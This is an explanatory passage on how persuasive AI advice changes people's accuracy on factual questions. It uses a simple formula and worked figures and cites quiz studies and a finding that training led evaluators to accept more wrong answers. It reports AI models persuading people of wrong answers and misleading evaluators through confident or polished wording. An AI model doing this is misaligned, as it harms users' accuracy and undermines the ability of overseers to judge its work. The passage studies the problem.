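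Quiz questions are closer to ordinary use because they have right answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took an online quiz for a reward while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer. Claude was more persuasive than people with a financial incentive to persuade, both when it argued for the right answer, which raised quiz scores, and when it argued for a wrong one, which lowered them.

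The effect of persuasive advice on users' accuracy therefore depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose people would answer a share *b* of questions correctly on their own, and the assistant answers a share *a* correctly. People who are wrong accept the assistant's right answers with probability *s*, and people who are right abandon their answers for its wrong ones with probability *w*. If people's mistakes are independent of the assistant's, their accuracy after hearing its advice is

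b + a(1 − b)s − (1 − a)b·w

The second term counts the mistakes the assistant corrects, and the third counts those it causes. If right and wrong answers are equally persuasive (*s* = *w*), the formula simplifies to b + s(a − b). Making the assistant more persuasive then helps people if it is right more often than they are, and harms them if it is right less often.

Suppose people know 60% of the answers, the assistant independently knows 80%, and people who disagree with the assistant switch to its answer half the time, whether it is right or wrong. They end up 70% accurate. If training raises the switching rate to 80% in both cases, their accuracy rises to 76%, although the assistant knows no more than before. If training raises the rate to 80% only when the assistant is wrong, their accuracy drops to 66.4%, which is still better than without the assistant but worse than before the training.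 Wen and colleagues found a similar imbalance, in which evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training but not noticeably more right ones.

The same assistant can therefore help on some questions and do harm on others. On an obscure topic where it is right 50% of the time and people are right 60% of the time, raising *s* and *w* from 50% to 80% would lower people's accuracy from 55% to 52%. The formula also assumes that people treat the assistant's answers the same way on every topic. If they check its answers more carefully when they know the subject, they will reject more of its mistakes there and fewer elsewhere. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also had advisers argue for right and wrong answers to factual questions. It found that people who dislike effortful thinking tended to be easier to persuade.

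Researchers disagree about what makes wrong factual answers convincing. The quiz study suggests that Claude's advantage may have come from expressing more conviction than people did, which would fit the evidence that raters and reward models favour an assertive tone. But in the 2026 contest with human experts, the AI models used fewer words of strong conviction than the people did, and adjusting for such language did not reduce their advantage. The tasks differed, and someone choosing a quiz answer may rely more on an adviser's confidence than someone weighing a policy does. A factual answer can also contain many claims without being any easier to check. The polished answer about `round(2.5)` gives three correct examples that all make its wrong conclusion more believable.
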